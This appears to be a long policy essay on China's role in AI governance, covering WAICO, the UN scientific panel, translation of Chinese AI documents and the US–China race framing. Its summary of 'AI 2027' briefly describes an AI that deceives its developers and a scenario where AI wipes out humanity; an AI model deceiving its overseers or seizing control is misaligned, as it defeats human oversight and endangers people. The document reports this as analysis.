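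CnAISDA is more like Western institutes than it first appears, since CAISI cannot stop a release either. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and Tanner and colleagues list five companies that have signed one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Unlike CAISI, CnAISDA seems to have no staff of its own who examine unreleased models. This is a problem for foreign institutes, because a partner that doesn't run tests has few results to exchange. CnAISDA gave the network a point of contact, but it was not among the members when the network changed its name ten months later. Some contact between the two sides takes place in expert dialogues instead.

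### Beijing's own proposals

China had begun making its own proposals two weeks before the Bletchley summit. On 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. The text says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their size or political system, and it opposes exclusive groups and ideological dividing lines. It also calls for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. Most of what Wu Zhaohui said at Bletchley was already in this text.

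In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted China's resolution on capacity-building. Each government supported the other's text. Kerry points out that both resolutions gave priority to development, and suspects that while safety and ethics dominate policy discussions in rich countries, many other countries care more about AI's benefits. China aimed its resolution at those other countries, and the United States gave up little by supporting it.

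In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration issued its plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan has 13 points on subjects such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and safety, and it supports the scientific panel and the dialogue that the UN was then setting up. On the same day Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Xi promoted the proposal again that autumn at the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' meeting there.

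In less than three years, China went from a list of principles to an organisation with a treaty. The principles emphasised the UN's central role, yet Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese financial news service, describes WAICO as independent and outside the UN system. Beijing presents it as supporting the UN. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, instead describes WAICO as part of a long effort to build an alternative to existing rules. The two readings are compatible, because China can strengthen the UN, where many countries support it, and still want a body headquartered in Shanghai.

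### What WAICO is and what it can do

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries had joined by the end of the month. In November the ministry's spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members and announced that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

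The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. It still needed two more when China ratified it, and the spokesman was still talking about preparations. When Xi announced in July that WAICO had been set up, the agreement was not yet in force.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyses the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian uses of AI. Its tasks are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it, help members build capacity, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. It should also promote convergence with the UN's work. Its tasks do not include inspecting companies or restricting dangerous models. Magliveras nevertheless thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles, which would give it real influence because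 nobody at the UN is negotiating a treaty to regulate AI.

A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present and tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to be present, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13 for the original 29 members, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20, rounded up, is 14.) The rules look odd with only three members, because two could then make decisions for an organisation meant to represent dozens. Magliveras's worry about this early period has some basis, though a quick round of ratifications would end it.

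Funding is a more lasting concern. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into classes, including a special one for the poorest. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Many members are poor, and if China and Chinese companies end up paying for most of the training and equipment, equal votes in the Council may give the other members little influence.

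Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, makes a similar point in the newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), observes that most states take part in discussing the rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. She asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological strength or simply widen the space for Chinese influence. SESEC, a European project, asks almost the same question about standards. The shared doubt is notable because Russia is a founding member of WAICO.

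### Does WAICO speak for the Global South?

Chinese state media have made the same claim as Xi. CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster, made it a month before the signing. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (Yan, 2026), a commentary on a government news site, treats the 29 signatures as proof of a shift in global governance.

The membership list allows a rough test. SESEC names 37 members, with 16 under Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Nine had already joined at least one of the seven initiatives in the UN's count: Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. The other 28 come from the group of 118 countries that had joined none. WAICO therefore gives countries such as Laos, Zambia and Togo a place in an international AI governance initiative, which they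 did not have before and which Western governments had six years to offer them. But about 90 of the 118, or roughly three-quarters, are not on WAICO's list either.

Several of the South's largest countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, are also missing from it. Seven of the 11 BRICS countries are members. India's absence weakens the claim most, because India is the world's most populous country and had just hosted an AI summit on behalf of developing countries. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may have kept it out, and warns that India risks isolation. India could equally have concluded that it would gain little from joining a rival's organisation.

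A Chinese research centre estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population, but China alone accounts for about 1.4 billion of the people and Russia for much of the land.

Some members also take part in American-led initiatives. Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in late June 2026, and to WAICO three weeks later. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that India and the Gulf states now offer AI technology to developing countries as well. A government may join WAICO for training places and cheap models without endorsing Beijing's view of who should govern AI.

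China has a better case on priorities. Organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO also puts capacity-building first, and Xi has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). That averages 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, which is useful but small.

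The figures from Geneva also show that WAICO does not represent scholars such as Okolo, who put present harms first. WAICO is an organisation of governments, several of them authoritarian, and SESEC mentions observer status only for other states and intergovernmental bodies. Of the five neglected subjects on the UN's list, WAICO takes up capacity and access to technology. It leaves out AI in armed conflict because its remit is civilian. It is fair to call WAICO a voice on development for a group of governments in the Global South, but the evidence falls well short of supporting the broader claim.

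### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN has also created two AI bodies in which every country has a stake. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked for two diplomats, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to lead talks on how the bodies should work. The General Assembly approved the terms in August 2025.

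The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals. Two are American and two are Chinese: Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business. When the General Assembly voted on the list in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, were in favour, the United States and Paraguay were against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

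Chinese experts make up 5% of the UN panel, compared with 3% of the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, but with numbers this small the difference amounts to one person. The important change is who appoints the members. Britain started the earlier report and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it, while the UN panel answers to the General Assembly, where China has the same vote as every other member. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so the people involved are not all new.

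The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, companies, scientists and civil society. The chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about growth and adoption, and the EU argued for an independent scientific baseline. Some participants in a later expert discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. Magliveras doubts that anything the UN has started can lead to binding law.

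China used the same week in Geneva to raise model testing, a subject it had been excluded from discussing on the second day at Bletchley. At the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency runs, CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and model-testing capacity. The network of safety institutes does similar work, but this initiative is in a setting where nobody can keep China out. Its success will depend on whether institutes with access to American models join, and so far they have had little reason to.

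The dialogue's future is uncertain. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

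## Why do so few Chinese sources reach English-language readers?

Most Chinese writing on AI reaches English-language readers only if somebody chooses to translate it. English writing reaches Chinese AI researchers more easily because many of them read English, while few Western researchers read Chinese. Andrew Ng, who has run AI teams at Google and Baidu, described this as a kind of asymmetry in a 2017 interview with the Atlantic.

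Nobody seems to have counted how many Western AI safety researchers could read a Chinese policy document, so the best evidence comes from people who work in both languages. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) reported that Chinese outlets translated and analysed major Western developments "within a day or two", including a report on malicious uses of AI, breakthroughs at DeepMind and OpenAI, and even an opinion piece by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. Ding credited China's large and competitive technology press. By contrast, a 2017 book on AI strategy by Tencent's research institute, which discussed ethics and governance at length, got little attention in English.

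The imbalance also misled Western readers. According to Ding, Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI, partly because few of them looked at Chinese companies' technical work. In a Chinese-language essay based on interviews with Tencent insiders, Li Guofei, a writer respected among Chinese investors, reported that departments treated customer data as their private property and that very few engineers worked only on improving algorithms. People who read Chinese could have checked headlines about China's tech giants against this essay.

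### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

The AI Frontiers study of Chinese media gives a more detailed picture of what crosses into Chinese. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gathered 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four recent essays on advanced AI:

- "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (13 sources)
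- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (six)
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others (more than 20)
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (more than 20)

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Much of the best coverage came from two WeChat accounts focused on AI, AI Era and Synced, which each have millions of followers. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out and called him "gentle and elegant", although he supports chip export controls against China.

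The study classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's claims. AI Frontiers describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, which may be fair, but a neutral summary doesn't show that its writer or readers agreed with the essay.

Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60% for sources on "AI 2027" and 18% for those on "The Adolescence of Technology". Judging from these percentages, only about half of the sources on the other two essays mentioned it, even though one calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI and the other is about how rival states could deter each other.

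Some omissions were clearly deliberate. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes most of this to writers and editors rather than state orders, because the original essays are freely available in China and some Chinese sources discuss the sensitive parts openly. It also suggests that Chinese readers may be more interested in technology than geopolitics.

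An earlier and smaller study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, examined nine items, most of them from the first few days after "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. Going by its descriptions, five of the nine mention the US–China rivalry, close to the later study's 60%, though the two samples probably overlap. Two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, ran the same article with a timeline that left out China. The most faithful short summary appeared on a site for programmers and had 24 views. Its author presented "AI 2027" as science fiction.

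The same study found only one full Chinese translation of "AI 2027", apparently produced by an AI model. The translation had 105 views, while a discussion thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had about 155,000. A translation attracts few readers by itself, and most of the Chinese audience found the essay through accounts and forums that condensed and debated it.

Neither study measured English-language coverage of Chinese texts, and no comparable study of it seems to be available. Such a study would take four prominent Chinese texts, such as the second edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, and record who covered them in English, how soon, and what the coverage left out. A reader of the earlier study also asked for an analysis of how the American press covered "AI 2027". Without that baseline, it is hard to say whether 20-odd Chinese articles are a lot. The 2026 study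 doesn't describe its search method, so a different search could change its percentages. Both studies are good evidence that Western AI safety writing reaches a sizeable Chinese public, but the claim that Chinese writing lacks such a public in English still depends mainly on translators' testimony.

### "A primary" or "the world's primary" centre?

Even when a Chinese document reaches English readers, a single word in the translation can change how they understand it. The best-known case is the AI development plan that China's State Council, its cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan says that by 2030 China should become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main (or major) artificial intelligence innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the".

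Two English translations of the State Council's AI development plan translate one phrase differently. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which became a standard reference, has "the world's primary AI innovation center", while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". Participants in a 2019 workshop of British, Chinese and Japanese scholars preferred "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Changing "the" to "a" leaves room for other primary centres, in California or London, instead of putting China first.

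Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, used the plan in a speech in Washington in November 2017. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes his version of its three steps: by 2020 China would have caught up, by 2025 it would be "better than us", and by 2030 "they will dominate the industries". Schmidt wanted the American government to act, and he told the country to "get our act together".

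Schmidt's version goes further than even the stronger translation. In the DigiChina text, the 2025 goal is for "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level, but Schmidt dropped the "some". The 2030 goal is to become the world's primary centre for innovation, which is not the same as dominating an industry. The Washington Examiner's headline then presented the plan to "dominate" AI as the Chinese military's, although it came from the cabinet and deals largely with the economy and public services.

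Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later helped to launch CnAISDA, answered this reading on a panel with Schmidt in Beijing in November 2019. In the published version, *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), Fu argued that American fear came partly from a misreading, and that China wanted to be a global centre of innovation, not "the" only or exclusive one. Fu also thought that China should publish proper translations of its major documents, an implicit admission that the Chinese government had left the job to others.

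The softer reading has good support. On the day the plan came out, before the argument with Schmidt, the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017) gave the goal in English as "becoming a global innovation center", so Fu did not invent the milder meaning two years later to reassure the Americans.

Other official English wording offers less support for Fu's reading. *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, a report by Wang (2017) for the state broadcaster CGTN, used "the world's premier" centre a day after the plan's release. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) uses both "a major global" centre and "the world's major" centre. Chinese also has a simple phrase for "one of", 之一. The Chinese text of Fu's speech uses it to explain the goal, but the sentence in the plan doesn't.

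The rest of the plan is ambitious however one translates this phrase. The same sentence calls for Chinese theory, technology and applications to reach world-leading levels overall, and a bullet point below it includes the phrase "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". Wang Zhigang, then a vice-minister of science and technology, used the same expression when presenting the plan to Chinese readers. Ma (2017) wrote in the China Daily article *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard* that the country "scrambles to lead the world" in AI.

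"A major centre" is thus at least as good a translation of the disputed phrase as "the primary centre", and probably better. Fu was right about that, but this doesn't mean China's aims were modest. The plan states a wish for China to be among the leaders and, in some passages, ahead of everyone, but it contains no stated intention to dominate the world's AI industry.

DigiChina's wording can't have caused the first alarm either, because DigiChina didn't publish its translation until 1 August 2017. Ten days earlier, Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) had described the plan as a challenge to the United States, and a newspaper headline that a member of a defence forum copied into *Chinese Economics Thread* had read "World dominance in three steps". The translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, published an analysis with the translation, *China's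 Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). They called it an error to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", and pointed to domestic aims such as holding down the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. They also wrote that China clearly aspired to lead the world in the next generation of AI.

The stronger wording lasted, though. OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in its policy database, gives the goal as becoming the "primary" centre. European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions*, from the European business lobby in China, gives it as becoming "the dominant global player". Most people who read such summaries will never check the Chinese text, and many won't check the translation. Careful translators gave readers enough context to avoid the mistake, but others repeated the phrase without it.

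### Who translates, and what they choose

English-language readers depend on a handful of small projects for Chinese documents on AI. Jeffrey Ding started the ChinAI newsletter and does most of the work himself, alongside a full-time job as a professor at George Washington University. He calls it "(sometimes) weekly" and funds it through voluntary subscriptions. A note on one ChinAI translation, *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”*, describes the newsletter's translations as "informal and unofficial".

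Four people translated the 2017 plan for DigiChina, according to its *AI Policy and China*. By about 2020 the project had published more than 80 translations and analyses, its head said in Stanford FSI's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. That is a lot for a small team, but not all of these are translations, and they cover the whole of Chinese technology policy. The Ford Foundation is a major funder of DigiChina, which was still publishing in 2026, including its *Forum* on the new five-year plan.

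CSET works more like a translation office. Its English version of the Ministry of Education's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) credits an outside language company as translator and a single CSET employee as editor. China Law Translate, founded by the lawyer Jeremy Daum, specialises in laws and regulations. Concordia AI mostly selects and summarises, and focuses more on safety than the others do. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, publishes the newer China AI Bulletin every two weeks. Its *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* explains why the bulletin is needed: Chinese regulation is spread over many agencies, and there is too much material for any one organisation to follow, so foreigners who discuss cooperation often rely on an "incomplete or outdated picture".

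Because so few people translate Chinese sources, each choice about what to translate has a large effect. Ding lets ChinAI's readers vote on the next translation from a short list, which is democratic but means that English-speaking readers pick what already interests them. ETO also takes requests. Its tool Scout summarises Chinese technology news, and ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists the editors' 29 favourite items from about two months. About a third of these concern chips or computing centres, many others concern funding and industrial competition, and only one concerns ethics reviews for dangerous AI systems.

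Scout's selection is reasonable, since it covers technology in general and many of its readers work on American policy. But someone who followed China only through Scout would read mostly about chips and money, and much less about safety tests and scientists' warnings than a reader of Concordia AI would. The one item on ethics reviews also shows that translation can be slow. The list dates that draft regulation to August 2025 and presents the translation as new in July 2026. CSET may have put it online somewhat earlier, but the delay is still much longer than the "day or two" that Ding observed in the other direction.

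When so few people translate Chinese AI writing, nobody else is in a position to catch their mistakes. Ding, the best-known of these translators, reported that CAICT's safety benchmark had shrunk until it tested for little besides hallucination. For some months, English readers who relied on Ding had reason to think that China's leading test of AI safety was being scaled back. Ding withdrew the finding in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, having overlooked CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code. In July 2025, CAICT had assessed 15 such models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI and rated two of them high-risk. The correction was based on a 40-page Chinese report from November 2025, about half of which Ding had read at the time.

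Good translators show where they have made a choice. In a note to its translation of China's plan for AI in education, CSET explains that it translates 强国, literally "strong nation", as "powerhouse", and that others sometimes use "superpower". DigiChina could have added a similar one-line note on 主要 in 2017.

AI has made translation much cheaper. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* links to side-by-side Chinese and English texts created with Anthropic's model Claude. Another newsletter, Sinification, published an essay by a Chinese scholar, Huang (2025), in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* and labelled it a "lightly edited machine translation". Anybody can now get a usable English version of a Chinese regulation within minutes, but they must first know that the regulation exists, and then work out whether it matters. Creemers and colleagues judged that several passages in the 2017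 plan were included to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy, with no intended effect on policy, which a reader can't learn from even an accurate translation.

### Causes on the Western side

Suspicion has kept some Chinese experts out of meetings. Several people at the 2019 workshop said they had attended or knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI from which Chinese participants had been excluded. These were recollections, and no one has published a count of such meetings. The suspicion often has a basis, because Chinese universities and companies can have military ties and Chinese law gives the state wide powers over them. Even so, excluding Chinese experts is a problem when the meeting is about what they think.

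Visa rules matter mainly for conferences. A researcher who can't get a visa in time misses the conversations where people find co-authors and learn whose work to read. Organisers can reduce the problem by holding events in different countries. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, met in Beijing as early as 2014, but meetings on AI ethics and safety have been slower to move around. There seem to be no published figures on how many Chinese safety researchers have missed a meeting because of a visa, so any estimate of the effect would be a guess.

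Funding is better documented, at least for the study of China in general. In a presentation, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) reported that several programmes had stopped funding fieldwork in China and that applications for its own travel grants had risen 80% in two years. It expected universities to cut back further because federal support for language teaching and regional studies had been reduced. Few of the scholars who lose this money would have worked on AI, but translators and analysts of Chinese policy train in such programmes, so cuts made now will have effects for years.

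The culture of the English-language discussion has also contributed. Much of the argument about AI safety takes place on forums such as LessWrong, where for a long time some prominent participants considered China too far behind to matter. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post, collects examples, including a statement by the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. The post was a deliberate search for bad predictions, though it also lists some good ones, so it doesn't show what most members believed. Still, people who think Chinese AI is unimportant have little reason to read Chinese work on making it safe.

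This dismissal is the opposite of the mistake Ding described in 2019, when Western observers overestimated the strength of Chinese companies. It would be strange for one prejudice to produce both errors. They are easier to explain if most of the people who made them had no access to Chinese sources.

### Causes on the Chinese side

Censorship limits what there is to translate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese censors now use AI to block material before it spreads instead of deleting it afterwards. Citizens who know the risks avoid some subjects and use coded language for others, which leaves the censors' systems, and presumably foreign researchers, with less data to learn from. One of the few Chinese bloggers to cover the US–China parts of "AI 2027" in detail called China 东大, roughly "East Big", a nickname that a foreigner searching for "China" would miss.

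Self-censorship is harder to see because what a writer decides not to write leaves no trace. The studies of Chinese media detect it by comparing Chinese summaries with their Western originals. The omissions they found mostly concern the party and rivalry with the United States, while warnings about losing control of AI remained largely intact. If Chinese experts are as careful in their own work as the journalists were in summarising Amodei, English readers can expect frank Chinese writing on technical dangers but very little on whether the party itself could misuse AI, a gap that better translation would not fill.

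Closed policymaking also hides the arguments behind a decision. A foreign reader usually sees a finished plan or a consultation draft but not the dispute between ministries that shaped it. Even bodies that publish a lot hold back details. CAICT named the companies whose coding models it tested, but Ding found that it made most of its results anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which systems did badly. Some of the process is visible, though. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has explained in an English-language interview how experts influenced changes to China's rules on generative AI.

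The Chinese government also discourages some personal contact. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Such an instruction affects the people Western researchers would most like to question. It is unclear how widely it applied or whether it covered academics working on safety.

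### How much does each cause explain?

Chinese documents that are already public, such as TC260's framework or CAICT's report of November 2025, reach few English-language readers mainly because of the language barrier, a shortage of people who can pick out and explain the important texts, and a lack of interest among readers. Censorship can't be the main obstacle, since the authorities wanted people to read these documents, and visas can't be either, since the documents are online. The main causes are mostly on the Western side, although Beijing could remove part of the problem by following Fu's advice and issuing good translations with its documents.

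China is mainly responsible for the lack of access to material that isn't public. Even if all Western researchers learned Chinese, they still wouldn't know what the ministries argued about, which models failed CAICT's tests or what a cautious professor left out of an article. Beijing's travel restrictions make this worse, because private conversation is one of the few ways to learn such things. Western suspicion and visa rules also prevent some conversations that Beijing would have allowed.

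The first group of causes probably explains more of the underrepresentation, because the complaint is usually about Chinese views that are public but ignored. This is a judgement, since no one has measured how often English-language safety papers cite Chinese policy documents, and there is no way to count the articles that Chinese authors never wrote.

The second count would be fairly easy to make, and machine translation has made it more informative. If language was the main barrier, English-language citations of Chinese documents should have risen quickly once good AI translation became widely available. If they have hardly moved, the problem is more that English-language readers don't know about these documents or don't care to read them.

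## Does the picture of an AI race match what Chinese experts and officials say about risk?

Many English-language writers on AI policy assume that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If so, an American company that slows down for safety may let a Chinese rival that doesn't slow down take the lead. The assumption is partly a claim about what people in China want and fear, and Chinese sources offer a way to check it.

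### Four versions of the race argument

The four essays whose Chinese reception AI Frontiers studied are among the best-known statements of the argument, but their authors disagree about China's aims.

In "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and superintelligence to follow soon after, once AI systems take over AI research. He thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He assumes China's leaders will make an all-out effort as soon as they understand this, building data centres faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms and model weights. He therefore wants much tighter security at American laboratories and a government-led project. He thinks safety depends on the size of the lead, because a country two years ahead could spend some months making its systems safe and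 still be ahead, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow.

Dario Amodei makes a similar calculation in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), but he worries more about an authoritarian government with AI-run surveillance, propaganda and weapons. He singles out the Chinese Communist Party because it combines advanced AI with autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He argues that a general pause wouldn't work because authoritarian countries would carry on. Instead, he wants democracies to deny China chips and use some of the time they gain to develop AI more carefully.

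In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that China's leaders would react to an American crash programme mainly with fear. They expect Beijing to see it as a bid for permanent dominance and try to sabotage it, as Washington would with a Chinese programme. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter both sides from rushing ahead recklessly. They also think the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

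"AI 2027" (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario that does not recommend what either side does. China falls behind because it lacks chips, brings its best researchers together under state direction and steals an American model. The leading American company then finds signs that its newest AI is deceiving it, while China is only a couple of months behind. In one ending the Americans carry on and AI eventually wipes out humanity, and in the other they slow down and people keep control.

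Only Aschenbrenner and Amodei treat an American lead as a main source of safety. In "AI 2027", the fear of losing the lead causes the disaster.

### The critics, and whether China is racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised this way of thinking years earlier in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race. Such talk can make governments more suspicious and less willing to cooperate, even if nobody is racing. An actual race would give developers an incentive to skimp on safety and could make conflict more likely. Winning it would also be dangerous, because it would concentrate power in very few hands.

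Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) found little evidence that China's government was trying to win a race to superintelligence, and argued that American policies meant to win such a race could start one. He has a stake in cooperation with Beijing, which is a reason to check his evidence but not to dismiss it. He co-led the World Internet Conference's report on AI safety, and the CAC organises that conference.

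More recent evidence is mixed. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. But they are also building very large models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Remler (2026) rejects the idea that Chinese developers care only about applications. DeepSeek's founder presents his company as a pure research laboratory devoted to AGI, and Remler thinks Moonshot and Zhipu AI have a similar vision.

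Chinese companies are competing with American ones, and some of them want AGI. But Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on a national effort to reach superintelligence first and use it for domination. Moonshot's decision to let anyone download Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with such an effort, because a government that expected its best model to bring military supremacy would be unlikely to allow this. The government might still decide differently about a later model.

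### Scientists who warn and scientists who doubt

One of the earliest detailed Chinese warnings is a 2021 paper by seven researchers, including Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They wrote that if an AI system kept improving itself until it far surpassed people, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures (Sheehan's translation). Gao later described AGI as a distant possibility, but this doesn't contradict the warning, since he can think AGI would be extremely dangerous without expecting anyone to build it soon.

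Huang has been writing about the subject since 2015, when he predicted a "superbrain" and was mostly hopeful about it. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he told an interviewer that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer was to make stronger shields. He expects AGI in about 2045. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based largely on Chinese-language sources, adds that Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

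Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the AI-45° Law, which says that AI capability and safety should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. It is more a slogan than a law, because nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. But Zhou's laboratory does some of the best Chinese research on testing models for dangerous abilities.

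Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, worries mainly about the faults of existing systems. In a 2022 speech in Wuzhen he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still crude. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, not that they had hostile aims. At the time he dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such faults.

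Other experts want stronger rules. Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, complained on a 2025 panel that dumplings face more safety regulation than AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*. In a Chinese academic journal, the legal scholar Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He argued that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or use of specific high-risk technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, AI Safety in China reports.

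Western readers would recognise nearly all of these positions, including the disagreement about timing.

### Development first

Chinese officials rarely describe safety and development as alternatives, but when they rank the two, they usually put development first. Policy advisers often repeat an old party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." In this view, falling behind is itself a safety problem. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for both faster progress in AI and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

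In a November 2025 report, CAICT proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe risks that already occur in current systems come first. Chatbot data leaks are a medium priority because they are common but less serious. CAICT rated AGI self-awareness and loss of control medium-to-low because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

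The ranking suggests that Chinese institutions consider loss of control but worry about it less than Hinton or Bengio do. Many Western experts would accept the reasoning and dispute only the probability. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's report doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed them.

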